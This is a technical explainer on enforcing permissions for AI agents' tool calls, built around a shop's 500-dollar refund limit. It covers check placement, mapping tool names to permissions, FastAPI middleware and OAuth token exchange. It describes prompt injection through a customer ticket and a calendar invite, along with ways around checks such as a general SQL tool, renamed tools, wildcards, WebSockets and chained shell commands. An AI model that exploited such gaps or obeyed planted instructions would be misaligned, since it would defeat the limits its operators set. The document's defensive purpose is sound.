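# Middleware and tool wrappers for enforcing AI agent permissions

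## How a tool call reaches a service, and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Developers offer each action, such as looking up an order or running a shell command, to the model as a tool, which is a function, web API or database query with a name and a description. Many of these tools began as ordinary software with access rules designed for human users, so developers who connect an agent to them often add a permission check somewhere between the model and the data.

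Developers can put a permission check in several places. HTTP middleware is code in a web service that processes each request before it reaches the code that handles it, and each response afterward. A tool wrapper is code around one tool that decides whether the tool's function runs. Agent middleware does similar work inside an agent framework, around the model's turns and tool calls. A gateway is a separate service that tool calls pass through on their way to the tools. Developers can also build the check into the tool server itself, such as a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that agents use to list and call tools. The choice matters because the location affects what information the check can use and how it can be bypassed.

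Suppose a support worker at an online shop may issue refunds of less than 500 dollars, and anything larger needs her manager's approval. The shop gives her an agent that reads customer tickets, looks up orders and issues refunds on her behalf. A customer wants 900 dollars back for a broken laptop, and the worker types "refund this order in full". Some piece of software has to block the refund, even though nobody means any harm.

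### From the worker's sentence to a row in the database

The agent's application sends the worker's sentence to the model together with definitions of the available tools. Each definition contains a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these definitions become part of the system message, so the model reads them as additional text.

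The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, a call has an identifier, a name and an input object. The refund would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "create_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 900 }
}
```

A tool call has no effect until the application runs it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The application reads the call, runs the HTTP request or database query, and returns the result.

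The framework, or code that the developers wrote by hand, then dispatches the call by looking up the name `create_refund`, parsing the arguments and calling the matching function. OpenAI's sample code branches on the name and raises an error for any name it does not contain, which stops calls to tools that the model invented. Neither this check nor schema validation catches a call to a real tool with the wrong amount, such as 900 instead of 90, because both amounts are valid numbers. OpenAI also advises developers to expect several calls in one response, so a check that runs only once per model turn could approve an order lookup and miss the refund that follows it.

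The function then builds a network request, such as `POST /refunds`, with the amount in the body and an access token in the header. The refund service validates the token, runs its own logic and inserts a row into a database table, normally under the service's own database account. The model receives the outcome as a tool result, and the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tool calls. A refusal can also be returned to the model as an error result, so the agent can tell the worker that she needs her manager.

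The refund appears as `create_refund` in the framework, `POST /refunds` on the network, and an `INSERT` in the database. A check at any of these stages has to map the string it receives to a permission such as `refunds:create`, usually with a table that lists the permission for each action.

A developer's control over a tool call depends partly on where the tool runs and how much of the call the model writes. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the application usually receives the call after execution has finished, too late for a check in the shop's dispatch code. The refund tool runs on the shop's side, so it does not have this problem. OpenAI recommends leaving out arguments that the application already knows. In its example, a `submit_refund()` function has no parameters, and ordinary code supplies the order number. OpenAI suggests this to reduce the model's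 work, but it also prevents the model from naming another customer's order. It would not settle the laptop case, because the laptop really did cost 900 dollars.

### Who is asking, and who decides

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined terms still used for such checks. Authentication is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization is granting a principal access to information. A principal is the entity that receives such grants, and hence the unit of accountability. A permission is a particular form of allowed access, such as read access or write access.

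When the refund service validates the token, it authenticates the caller but doesn't establish whether that caller may refund 900 dollars. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat this gap as a central weakness of current agents, because a valid token proves that a request came from known software but not that the operation fits the task or the rights of the person behind it.

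What a service can check depends on whose token the agent uses. If the shop gives the agent its own service account, the refund service authenticates "support-agent", finds that it may create refunds, and issues the refund without checking the worker's 500-dollar limit. If the token identifies the worker, the service can at least look up her limit. The token's scopes, which are named limits on what its holder may do with it, seldom express such a limit by themselves. As Surapani and colleagues observe, an ordinary OAuth scope such as `email.send` does not encode the task, the recipient or the chain of people and programs behind the request.

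The survey describes a tool call in seven parts, which make a useful list of the information a check might need. For the refund, they would be the chain of principals (worker, shop, agent), the operation, the target service, the arguments, the scope that the worker delegated, the time and session, and the evidence of what led to the call. The survey offers this as a shared vocabulary and claims no formal semantics for it. Most real checks have access to three or four of the seven.

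The check also has two parts, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines separately. A *policy enforcement point* enforces decisions when a subject requests a protected object, and a *policy decision point* computes those decisions by evaluating the applicable policies. In a small tool wrapper, a single line, `if amount >= 500`, does both jobs. In a larger system, the enforcement point sends the request to a policy engine and waits for a decision. If the engine is down, the enforcement point keeps the 900 dollars in the shop's account only if it fails closed, meaning that it refuses the action when the check breaks.

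### Every call, with no more power than it needs

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also lists design principles for protection, two of which recur throughout later writing about agent permissions. One of these, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. It applies during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and calls for suspicion of any design that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the manager cuts the worker's limit to 200 dollars at noon, an approval for a larger amount that the agent's framework stored at eleven is no longer valid.

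Agents make the principle harder to satisfy because a model chooses the action at run time and may have several ways to produce the same effect. A shop might put a correct check on `create_refund` but also give the agent a general SQL tool for reporting. If that tool's database account can write to the refunds table, the agent can add a refund there without going through the check.

Surapani and colleagues describe three common arrangements that fall short. Some systems approve a broad tool or a whole account before work begins, when nobody knows which calls the agent will make. Others shorten the list of tools that the model receives but don't restrict how it uses the remaining ones, so an agent with `create_refund` on its list can refund any amount. Still others log calls for later review, which helps auditors but doesn't reverse a payment.

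Checking each call in isolation can also miss problems that arise from several calls together. Two $450 refunds on the same order each pass a $500 limit, even though they total $900. The survey recommends enforcement that considers earlier calls and their order. In its example, an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, and no rule forbids either step alone.

The principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. It mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents at five levels, and the refund agent shows how different these can be. The refund agent should have only the support tools on its list. It should call the refund tool only when the current step needs a refund. The amount and the order should stay within bounds. Results returned to the model should leave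 out card numbers and other sensitive fields. If the agent hands a second agent a subtask, such as summarizing the ticket, the second agent should not inherit the right to pay. Developers are under some pressure to grant more than this, since an agent with many tools and broad credentials handles more requests without failing.

### The agent as a confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler permission to write files in its directory, SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and a user who had learned the billing file's name entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was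 lost.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. Checking for the billing file's name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate right to write there. He thought the problem was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one a given write should use. He also pointed out that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody added the license. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the debugging file, and could supply only one he already held.

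The shop's agent is in the compiler's position. It acts for a worker who is only allowed to refund less than 500 dollars, but it runs on a service account that can refund any amount. When the agent sends the 900-dollar refund under that account, the worker gets a refund she could not have issued from her own screen. The refund function may have been safe for years inside the worker's own session, but running it under the agent's account gives it extra authority, as the license did for the compiler.

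Surapani and colleagues see three differences from Hardy's older case. A probabilistic model conditioned on a prompt makes the choice. The authority comes from a chain of people, operators, programs and services instead of one user and one compiler. The hostile request can arrive inside an email or a document, whereas Hardy's user had to type it as a command.

### Instructions in the prompt, and instructions in the ticket

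The easiest way to impose the limit is to write "never refund 500 dollars or more" in the system prompt. A capable model will mostly comply. But the survey argues, soundly, that a prompt can't be an enforcement point, because compliance is probabilistic, can't be verified against every possible input, and leaves no record that any policy produced a decision. Surapani and colleagues accept that training can make models propose fewer unauthorized actions, and they want to use it as a first filter to reduce the load on the external check.

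A low failure rate offers less protection when an attacker can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile message succeeds 2 percent of the time and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. That might not matter much if the attack only affects the tone of a reply, but it matters if the attack can trigger a payment.

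Hostile instructions can reach an agent through the material it reads. For example, a customer can write a line in a ticket telling the agent to send a refund to a different card. When the worker asks for a summary of the ticket, the model receives her request and the customer's text in one context, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. If the model follows the planted line, the agent issues the refund using the worker's rights. This is prompt injection, which Surapani and colleagues classify as an authorization bypass, a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent acts on untrusted text with a person's authority. They argue that the severity depends on the authority the agent holds at that moment, and hardly at all on how clever the text is.

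That is an argument for small permissions, but they can't stop every planted request. The 500-dollar rule blocks a planted request for 900 dollars but allows one for 450, because the worker is permitted to refund that amount. To refuse the smaller request, a check would have to detect that it came from the ticket.

### Six places for the check

The survey distinguishes six placements for an enforcement point. The table applies each to the refund.

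| Placement | Facts available to the check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Guard next to the model | Tool name, schema and arguments, including the 900 | The state of the order; any call that takes another path |
| Guard in the agent's runtime, such as agent middleware | The worker's request, earlier steps, calls by sub-agents | Calls from outside its own framework |
| Tool wrapper | The exact arguments of `create_refund`, whichever model wrote them | Earlier steps, unless other code passes them on; hidden side effects of the function |
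| Gateway or tool server | The endpoint, the method, the target object and the claims in the token | The task, and any influence of the ticket's text |
| Sandbox or operating system | Files, processes and network connections | Whether a permitted connection carries a permitted refund |
| The service that owns the resource, for instance in its HTTP middleware | The operation and the resource | Often everyone except the holder of the credential |

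Surapani and colleagues trace one case to show that where a call is checked changes the outcome. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The assistant proposes a call to the HR system and then an email. The full design blocks both calls without having to recognize the sentence as malicious, because the user delegated only the right to read the calendar and the calls' arguments come from an untrusted source.

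If there is only one check, what happens to the email depends on where that check is. A guard next to the model can block the email tool by name, but it has no information that the invitation prompted the call unless the runtime supplies it, and a sub-agent that calls the tool directly avoids the guard. A tool wrapper can restrict emails to internal recipients, but this also blocks outside emails that the user asked for. A gateway receives a valid token and an outside address, so it must either refuse all such emails or let this one through. Only a guard in the runtime, with a record of where each piece of content came from, can block the email because the invitation prompted it. If a call bypasses the runtime, only a check at the email service can guarantee a refusal. The example is hypothetical, and the survey bases its ratings of the placements on a reading of other people's work, not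 on its own measurements.

A check near the model can use more information about the task, but it is easier to bypass than one near the resource. Surapani and colleagues conclude that developers should layer several checks, but they acknowledge that no standard yet requires every call in every framework to pass through an independent check.

The shop's 500-dollar refund limit depends only on the amount and the worker's name, so it belongs in the refund service, provided that the worker's identity is passed along with the call. The SQL tool is then the only remaining way around the limit. Only code close to the conversation has the information to try to check whether the worker asked for the refund.

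## Mapping action names to permissions

Suppose the shop's developers have since moved the refund route from `POST /refunds` to `POST /orders/{id}/refund` and renamed the tool from `create_refund` to `process_refund`, but the permission is still `refunds:create`. A developer has to explicitly map the new route and tool name to that permission, and a mistake in the mapping can let an unauthorized payment through even if the rest of the check works.

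### The decision rule

Let *a* be the action name and *x* its arguments. *R(a, x)* is the set of permissions that the call requires, *U* is the set that the user holds, and *G* is the set that the agent holds. The rule is then:

**Allow the call if and only if R(a, x) ⊆ U ∩ G.**

Both the user and the agent must have every required permission. GitLab, which hosts source code and runs AI agents on it, applies the same idea under the name "composite identity". In *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), GitLab asks that both the agent and the person who instructed it be authorized before the agent gets access.

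*R* depends on the arguments, so the refund amount can change whether the call is allowed. Suppose every refund requires `refunds:create`, and a refund of 500 dollars or more also requires `refunds:create_large`. The worker holds *U* = {`orders:read`, `refunds:create`}. The agent's service account can refund any amount, so *G* = {`orders:read`, `refunds:create`, `refunds:create_large`}. The intersection of *U* and *G* is {`orders:read`, `refunds:create`}.

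- For 300 dollars, R = {`refunds:create`}. The intersection contains it, and the check allows the call.
- For 900 dollars, R = {`refunds:create`, `refunds:create_large`}. The second permission is missing from the intersection, and the check refuses the call.

A check against *G* alone would have allowed both. If the manager gives the same instruction, the $900 refund goes through because her *U* includes `refunds:create_large`. The agent still can't delete customer accounts for her, even though she has the right to do so, because *G* doesn't include that permission.

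Developers can also attach the limit to the grant, so they don't need a new permission name for each threshold. A refund is then allowed if amount < min(L_U, L_G), where L_U is the user's limit and L_G is the agent's. If a worker has a limit of $500 and the agent has none, a $300 refund passes and a $900 refund fails. If the shop caps the agent at $200, the $300 refund fails too, although the worker could still issue it herself. The enforcement point needs both limits, which a plain list of permission names doesn't contain.

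### Four ways to build the mapping

An explicit table has one line per action:

```yaml
"POST /orders/{id}/refund": refunds:create
"shop/process_refund":      refunds:create
"shop/get_order":           orders:read
```

A short function beside the table adds the permission `refunds:create_large` when the amount reaches 500. GitLab's developers keep each mapping next to its route. For example, the endpoint `post ':id/issues'` has one setting for the tool name and another for the permission, both `create_issue`. GitLab's *REST API implementation guide* requires one permission setting and one test per endpoint, and a build command generates the reference documentation from the routes. For endpoints that need no specific permission, developers write the setting `skip_granular_token_authorization`, which reviewers can search for.

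Deriving permission names by convention saves that work. Under GitLab's *Job token permission development guidelines*, a GET request requires a `read_*` permission, and POST, PUT and DELETE requests require an `admin_*` permission. This is less precise, because the same permission covers both creating and deleting. GitLab's *Permissions Conventions* now prohibit new permissions with `admin`, `manage` or `write` in the name, and explain that `write` led to security incidents in which users who needed to create or update things could also delete them.

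A naming convention works badly for the refund. A rule that combines the HTTP method with the first part of the path turns `POST /orders/{id}/refund` into `orders:create`, which every clerk who takes telephone orders holds. Reversing the tool's name gives `refund:process`, a permission nobody has. GitLab's conventions allow special verbs for irreversible actions with a distinct meaning, and a refund arguably qualifies. But each exception needs its own entry, so the shop still has to maintain a small explicit table.

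A rule can apply to a class of tools grouped by effect, such as reading or deleting, or to a wildcard pattern in the tool's name. In Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* for its Azure SRE Agent, `*` stands for any text. CNOE, an open-source platform engineering project, documents a regular expression for its GitLab agent meant to block all write operations by matching prefixes such as `delete_`, `remove_` and `create_`. CNOE also offers a simpler read-only switch, which it recommends. A list of prefixes blocks every write only if the developer thinks of every verb. A shop that copied only those three prefixes would have blocked `create_refund` but would now allow `process_refund`.

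The four methods differ most when someone adds a tool. Suppose a developer adds `process_payout`, which sends money to suppliers.

| Mapping | Result for `process_refund` | Result for the new `process_payout` |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit table | `refunds:create` | No permission until someone adds a line |
| Convention: `verb_noun` becomes `noun:verb` | `refund:process`, which no role holds | `payout:process`, which no role holds |
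| Class | Write | Whatever class the developer declares |
| Wildcard: `process_*` requires `refunds:create` | `refunds:create` | `refunds:create`, so any support worker can pay suppliers |

For anything that moves money, the explicit table is the safest choice. Classes suit large catalogs of tools whose worst effects are similar.

### Classes in practice: GitLab Duo

GitLab Duo is the company's set of AI features, including agents that work on code and issues. In GitLab's *UX Proposal* for tool permissions, its designers counted about 30 tools and expected hundreds, too many for most administrators to set one by one. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes the resulting beta feature. Each tool belongs to one of three classes, and each class has a default mode:

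| Class | What its tools do | Default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Retrieve or display information | Always Allow |
| Write | Create or modify resources | Always Ask |
| Delete | Delete or irreversibly remove resources | Always Ask |

Under Always Ask, the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the call on a card that shows the tool's name and describes the action. A third mode, Always Deny, removes the tool from the agent's list. The designers had first proposed blocking delete tools by default. Administrators can change a single tool's mode for a group of projects or one project. The project's rule overrides the group's rule but cannot be less strict.

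The same documentation gives Always Allow as the default for a tool with no rule at any level, which contradicts the table. GitLab's merge request *Remove tool approval settings check, default to ask* explains the discrepancy. The fallback used to depend on a separate approval setting that defaulted to "allow", so a group with no rules could run write and delete tools without a prompt. The change ties the fallback to the tool's class, and only tools that read GitLab data now run without a prompt. Tools that read files on the user's computer now require approval too, since those files may contain secrets.

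Under these classes, the shop's `process_refund` would be a Write action. The worker would get an approval card for both the 300-dollar refund and the 900-dollar refund, and could approve both herself. The class limits what the agent does unattended, so the shop would still need a separate check on whether she is allowed to refund 900 dollars.

GitLab documents several cases where its rules fail to apply. *Agent tool governance* lists one as a known issue: the rules have no effect on agent workflows that run in CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test code. According to the same page, the agent receives no tools if the governance service has a persistent error. But the rollout plan in GitLab's *duo_workflow_local_tool_governance* lists a known case in which an error while the server resolves the rules produces an empty list of denied tools, so the administrator's denials are lost.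 An open chat also keeps the old rules after an administrator changes them, because the server writes the rules into a token when the session starts. Relying on such stale approvals goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

### How mappings break

A renamed tool is the simplest case. If the shop had a rule that denied `create_refund` to trainees, the rule would match nothing after the rename, and trainees could call `process_refund`. GitLab's developers found a similar mismatch in their own product. Administrators' rules used names from a central catalog, such as `get_work_item_notes`, while GitLab's MCP server offered the same capability as `gitlab_get_workitem_notes`. An administrator who denied the first name blocked the built-in tool, but the agent could still call the MCP version. GitLab counted 20 capabilities that agents could reach both ways. Nine of them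 had different names on the MCP server even without the `gitlab_` prefix. For example, `create_merge_request` appeared there as `save_merge_request`.

Gaps in a list of approved tools cause unnecessary approval prompts. GitLab reports in one fix that its own MCP tools were missing from such a list, so every call to one of them triggered a prompt. The fix adds the missing tools with the `gitlab_` prefix, because names without it would not match the agent's tools. Users notice and report unnecessary prompts, but a deny rule that has stopped matching produces no symptom until someone uses the tool, which is a good reason to prefer allowlists.

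The usual fix for mismatched names is an alias. Under GitHub's *Tool Renaming Guide*, developers who rename `get_issue` to `issue_read` add a line that resolves the old name to the new one, so users' existing configurations keep working. In GitLab's fix, each MCP tool specifies its corresponding catalog name, so a rule on that name covers both versions. This fix was behind a feature flag and off by default. An alias is safe only between tools with the same powers. GitLab's developers refused to treat `get_job` as an alias of `get_job_logs` because `get_job` returns more than the logs, and a rule denying access to the logs would also have blocked ordinary reads.

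Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, as when the shop's courier runs an MCP server with its own `process_refund` for shipping charges. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) tested four desktop applications that connect models to MCP servers, repeating each experiment five times for every pairing of application and model. When two servers offered a tool with the same name, one of the applications, Cursor, always called the tool that came first in its list, even when the model had picked the other. Cursor added the server's name as a prefix in the list it sent to the model, but ignored the prefix when it made the call. The tests used 2025 versions, so Cursor may behave differently now.

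In such a case, the check could approve the shop's refund while the application sends the order number and amount to the courier. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies these clashes as merge errors because the ambiguity appears only when an application combines the servers' tool lists. Developers can avoid the problem by using the server and tool names together, such as `shop/process_refund`, both to look up the permission and to route the call. This does not help if a server changes what a tool's arguments mean. If the amount switches from cents to dollars, a check that still compares it with 50,000 will allow a refund of 900 dollars. A stored hash of the tool's definition can reveal the change if the definition states the unit.

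An old wildcard can match a new tool, as `process_*` matched the supplier payouts. Rule order can make this worse. In Microsoft's policies, a global deny rule comes first, then any allow rule, then any ask rule. If the shop has allowed `process_*` and later adds an ask rule for `process_payout`, the allow rule applies first and nobody gets a prompt. The shop has to narrow the wildcard or deny the new tool.

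Finally, a tool may have no entry. If the lookup returns an empty set for an unknown name, then R(a, x) = ∅, and because the empty set is a subset of every set, the rule allows the call regardless of the caller. In Python, `PERMISSIONS.get(name, set())` allows calls to an unlisted tool in this way, while `PERMISSIONS[name]` raises an error that the enforcement point can turn into a refusal.

Libraries differ on what to do when no rule matches a call. ToolRegistry, a Python library for managing tools, blocks the call by default, while ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine* allows it. JFrog's *Configure Tool Policies* offers both behaviors, since its allow list blocks every unlisted tool and its deny list allows every unlisted tool. Default deny is the better setting for an agent that can pay people, though it breaks some features when a new tool is added.

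### Tools that can do anything

The mapping also fails for tools such as `run_sql` and `http_request`, even if nobody renames them. The agent can use the same `run_sql` tool to read an order's status or to insert a 900-dollar refund. With `http_request`, it can send the same `POST /orders/A-1042/refund` that the refund tool sends. A rule based only on the name must either require every permission that the tool's credentials allow or leave some of them unchecked. GitLab's developers took the cautious option and put `run_command`, which runs any shell command, in the same class as deletion.

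Developers can check an action's arguments as well as its name. Microsoft's policies accept a second pattern for the command, and GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* proposes rules that allow `npm *`, ask before `npm publish *` and deny `rm -rf *`. If several rules match, the strictest applies. Patterns like these work for routine commands from a cooperative model, but they are a weak security boundary if the check compares plain text. For example, `npm test; rm -r -f build` matches `npm *` but neither of the other patterns, so the check would allow it to delete the `build` directory.

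A SQL parser is better than text matching, but in PostgreSQL even a SELECT statement can call a function that writes data. HTTP requests are easier to check if the shop's API has one route per operation. The check can match the method and path against the same table that the web service uses, so a refund sent through `http_request` requires `refunds:create` and goes through the same test on the amount.

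Splitting the tool gives each operation its own name again. The shop could replace `run_sql` with `get_order_status` and `monthly_refund_report`, each with a fixed query and its own line in the table. This removes most of the guesswork but gives the model more definitions to read. GitHub (2025) instead merged several pull request tools into "fewer, more powerful tools" to take up less of the model's context. Its later `projects_write` tool can create, update and manage project items (GitHub, 2026), so an administrator cannot use the tool's name to allow creation but forbid updates.

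Restricting the credentials works even when the check misreads the arguments. If the reporting tool's database account is read-only, the database rejects an INSERT however the model phrases it. It also rejects a SELECT that calls a function that tries to write with that account's rights. If the token for `http_request` does not cover refunds, the refund service rejects the call. GitHub's MCP server also hides tools that a classic access token's scopes don't permit.

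Credentials are coarse, however, and an ordinary database grant to insert rows into the refunds table permits a 900-dollar refund as well as a 300-dollar one. A sensible setup for the shop would give `run_sql` a read-only account, handle payments through a separate `process_refund` tool, and check the amount in the refund service.

### A test for missing entries

Developers can catch many of these mistakes before release with a coverage test. The test lists every route and tool that the software registers, compares the list with the permission table, and fails the build if they differ:

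```python
def test_every_action_has_a_permission():
    registered = set(list_routes(app)) | set(list_tools(agent, servers))
    mapped = set(PERMISSIONS)
    assert registered - mapped == set()   # actions with no permission
    assert mapped - registered == set()   # entries for vanished actions
```

The two listing functions have to read from the running application's registries, because a hand-maintained list goes out of date just as the table does. The names should include the server, or two tools with the same name will share one entry. After the shop's renaming, the first assertion would fail on `shop/process_refund` and the second on the leftover `shop/create_refund`. A public route such as a health check needs an entry that marks it as public, so that there is a record that its exemption was deliberate.

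GitLab's developers run three tests of this kind against the live list on their MCP server. One checks that every tool declares whether it only reads data or can destroy it. Another checks that no tool already served under a catalog name also claims a catalog name as an alias. The third checks that no prefixed name can collide with an existing one. A separate build task, which GitLab documents for its GraphQL interface, catches misspelled permissions by comparing the permissions in the code with the official catalog.

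Agent Authz, a Python library in public beta as of August 2026, lets developers map a route, an agent tool, an MCP tool and a background worker to one business operation, and reports any registered path that lacks a final permission check. Its evidence is strongest for FastAPI, a Python web framework, because the library can inspect the assembled application. For ordinary agent tools and MCP tools, it generally relies on developers to declare what exists, so a tool they forget to declare is missing from the report.

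A coverage test checks only that an entry exists, not that it names the right permission. The build passes even if `process_payout` requires `refunds:create` or `run_sql` requires `orders:read`, so someone still has to review each new entry. Tools on an outside MCP server can change after the build, and only default deny at run time protects against new ones.

The test also doesn't prove that any code enforces the table. GitLab's developers warn that their rules do nothing unless a separate service checks them, and that the standard development setup leaves this check off. They also found that a chat session is a poor test, because the model receives the list of denied tools and refuses others with similar names, so a broken rule can seem to work. A better test bypasses the model by calling `process_refund` directly with the worker's identity and an amount of 900, then confirms that the refunds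 table has no new row.

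## Permission checks in a web service's HTTP middleware

The shop's refund service is an ordinary web service, so its developers can check refunds there without changing the agent. Suppose they wrote it in FastAPI, which is built on a smaller framework called Starlette. They could put the check in HTTP middleware or in a route dependency, a function that FastAPI calls before a particular route's handler. The two run at different stages of the request and have access to different information about the refund.

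### The order of execution

A `POST /orders/A-1042/refund` request goes through the middleware first. Each piece of middleware receives the request and a function named `call_next`, which passes the request on. If the middleware returns a refusal without calling `call_next`, nothing further runs. Otherwise the router compares the method and path with the registered routes and extracts the order number. FastAPI then parses the body, runs the route's dependencies, and calls the handler. The response goes back through the middleware in reverse order.

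When an application has several pieces of middleware, the one added last runs first on the request, as FastAPI's *Middleware* explains. This is easy to get wrong:

```python
app.add_middleware(Authenticate)   # reads the token, stores the caller
app.add_middleware(RefundLimit)    # needs the caller
```

Here `RefundLimit` runs before `Authenticate` has stored a caller. If the missing caller causes an error, the refund fails and somebody notices. If the code treats a missing caller as one with no limit, the 900-dollar refund goes through. Swapping the two lines makes `Authenticate` run first.

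Code after `call_next` runs too late to stop a payment, but it can still remove a card number from the response. Background tasks run even later, after all the middleware. If the handler queues a refund as a background task and returns "accepted", middleware that logs successful refunds will record the refund before it has happened.

### The refund check as middleware and as a dependency

As middleware, the 500-dollar check might look like this:

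```python
REFUND = re.compile(r"/orders/[^/]+/refund")

@app.middleware("http")
async def refund_limit(request: Request, call_next):
    if request.method == "POST" and REFUND.fullmatch(request.url.path):
        body = await request.json()
        if body.get("amount", 0) >= request.state.caller.limit:
            return JSONResponse({"error": "needs a manager"}, status_code=403)
    return await call_next(request)
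```

This refuses a request for 900 dollars. But the middleware runs before routing, so it has the path `/orders/A-1042/refund` and not the matched route, `/orders/{id}/refund`, and the regular expression has to repeat the router's work. If a developer later adds `/v2/orders/{id}/refund`, the expression won't match it, and the new route will pay refunds without this check.

The middleware can also get the amount wrong. If the refund service treats a missing amount as a request to refund the whole order, an agent told to "refund this order in full" might plausibly leave the amount out. The middleware reads the missing amount as zero and lets the request through, and the handler pays 900 dollars.

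A dependency can avoid both mistakes:

```python
class Refund(BaseModel):
    amount: Decimal | None = Field(default=None, gt=0)   # None: in full

async def checked_refund(id: str, refund: Refund,
                         caller=Depends(get_caller), db=Depends(get_db)):
    order = await db.lock_order(id)          # 404 if there is no such order
    amount = refund.amount or order.total
    if order.refunded + amount >= caller.limit:
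        raise HTTPException(403, "needs a manager")
    return order, amount

@app.post("/orders/{id}/refund")
async def refund_order(checked=Depends(checked_refund), db=Depends(get_db)):
    order, amount = checked
    await db.insert_refund(order, amount)
```

FastAPI calls `checked_refund` after routing, with the order number from the path and a validated body. The function loads the order, converts "in full" to an amount, and adds any earlier refunds, so a second refund of 450 dollars on the same order fails. `get_db` can follow the pattern in FastAPI's *Dependencies with yield*, which opens a database session and closes it even if an error occurs. FastAPI reuses a dependency's result within a request, so the check and the handler share a session, and the lock on the order can last until the handler inserts and commits the refund. Without the lock, two refunds of 450 dollars that arrive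 together could both pass.

A dependency can also read the matched route's template from the request. The developers could attach one dependency to a group of routes and have it look up each route in their permission table. Middleware can usually read the template only after `call_next` returns.

Middleware has the advantage of running on new routes without a developer having to remember to attach it, so it is a good place to reject requests without a valid token. The refund rule belongs in a dependency or deeper in the service, with a coverage test to catch routes that lack the check. If looking up the worker's limit raises an error, both versions fail closed because the handler never runs. A developer can undo that by catching the error and letting the request continue.

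### WebSockets and mounted applications

Middleware registered with `@app.middleware("http")` runs only on HTTP requests. Starlette's class for this kind of middleware forwards WebSocket connections, which stay open so that both sides can send messages, without running the check. The documentation for Responder, another Python framework, includes a middleware example that likewise forwards any connection whose type is not `http`. For WebSockets, it recommends writing the middleware directly against ASGI, the interface between Python web servers and applications.

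Dependencies work on WebSocket routes, but FastAPI runs them only once, when the client opens the connection. If the worker's chat window keeps a connection open all day and sends each refund as a message, the handler has to check every message itself.

Mounted applications have a different gap, which is that the main application's dependencies don't run on requests to them. Starlette's *The little ASGI framework that shines* includes a sample application that lists ordinary routes, a WebSocket route and a mounted directory of static files together. Developers can mount a complete second application in the same way, such as an old order system under `/legacy`. The main application's middleware runs on requests to the mounted application because it wraps the main router, but FastAPI attaches the main application's dependencies only to its own routes.

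| Request | Middleware added with `@app.middleware("http")` | Dependency declared for the whole main application |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP route in the main application | Runs | Runs |
| WebSocket route in the main application | Does not run | Runs once, at connection |
| HTTP route in a mounted application | Runs | Does not run |

Even when the middleware runs, its rule may not match the request's path. The regular expression above doesn't match `/legacy/orders/A-1042/refund`, so a refund through the old system would pass unchecked. FastAPI's page on middleware doesn't cover WebSockets or mounts, so developers should test both with a request that ought to fail. Agent Authz, the Python library for finding unguarded paths, includes mounted applications in its inventory of FastAPI routes.

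### How the service learns that an agent is acting for a user

Both versions of the check compare the amount with `caller.limit`, and the value of that limit depends on the token that the agent sends.

With a shared service account, the token identifies only `support-agent`, so the service can't apply the worker's limit. Some developers might add her name in a separate header, but then the service has to trust the agent's application to fill it in correctly, and anyone who obtains the account's credentials can put the manager's name there instead.

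If the agent forwards the worker's own token, the service applies her 500-dollar limit and refuses the 900-dollar refund. But the service can't distinguish the agent's requests from her own, so it can't apply a lower limit to the agent, and the log records the agent's actions as hers.

The authorization server, which issues the shop's tokens, can instead issue one that names both of them. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define how to request it. The agent's application sends the server the worker's token as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. It can also name the service it wants to call and the scopes it needs. The server validates both tokens and decides whether to issue a new one. The worker's token may contain a `may_act` claim that lists who is allowed to act for her, which the server can use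 in that decision. The new token might contain these claims, among others:

```json
{
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "sub": "worker-17",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the worker, and the `act` claim identifies the agent acting for her. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. They call it impersonation when a token makes the agent indistinguishable from the worker. A request without an `actor_token` can produce only an impersonation token.

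The service can now compute the limit as the smaller of the two:

```python
def limit_for(claims):
    limits = [USER_LIMITS[claims["sub"]]]
    if "act" in claims:
        limits.append(AGENT_LIMITS[claims["act"]["sub"]])
    return min(limits)
```

The table compares the three tokens for the worker and her manager. As before, both the manager and the agent's service account may issue large refunds, but only the manager may delete customer accounts. Each person's own token is assumed to carry all of that person's rights.

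| Token | 900-dollar refund for the worker | 900-dollar refund for the manager | Deletion of a customer account for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| The person's own token | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Exchanged token naming both | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

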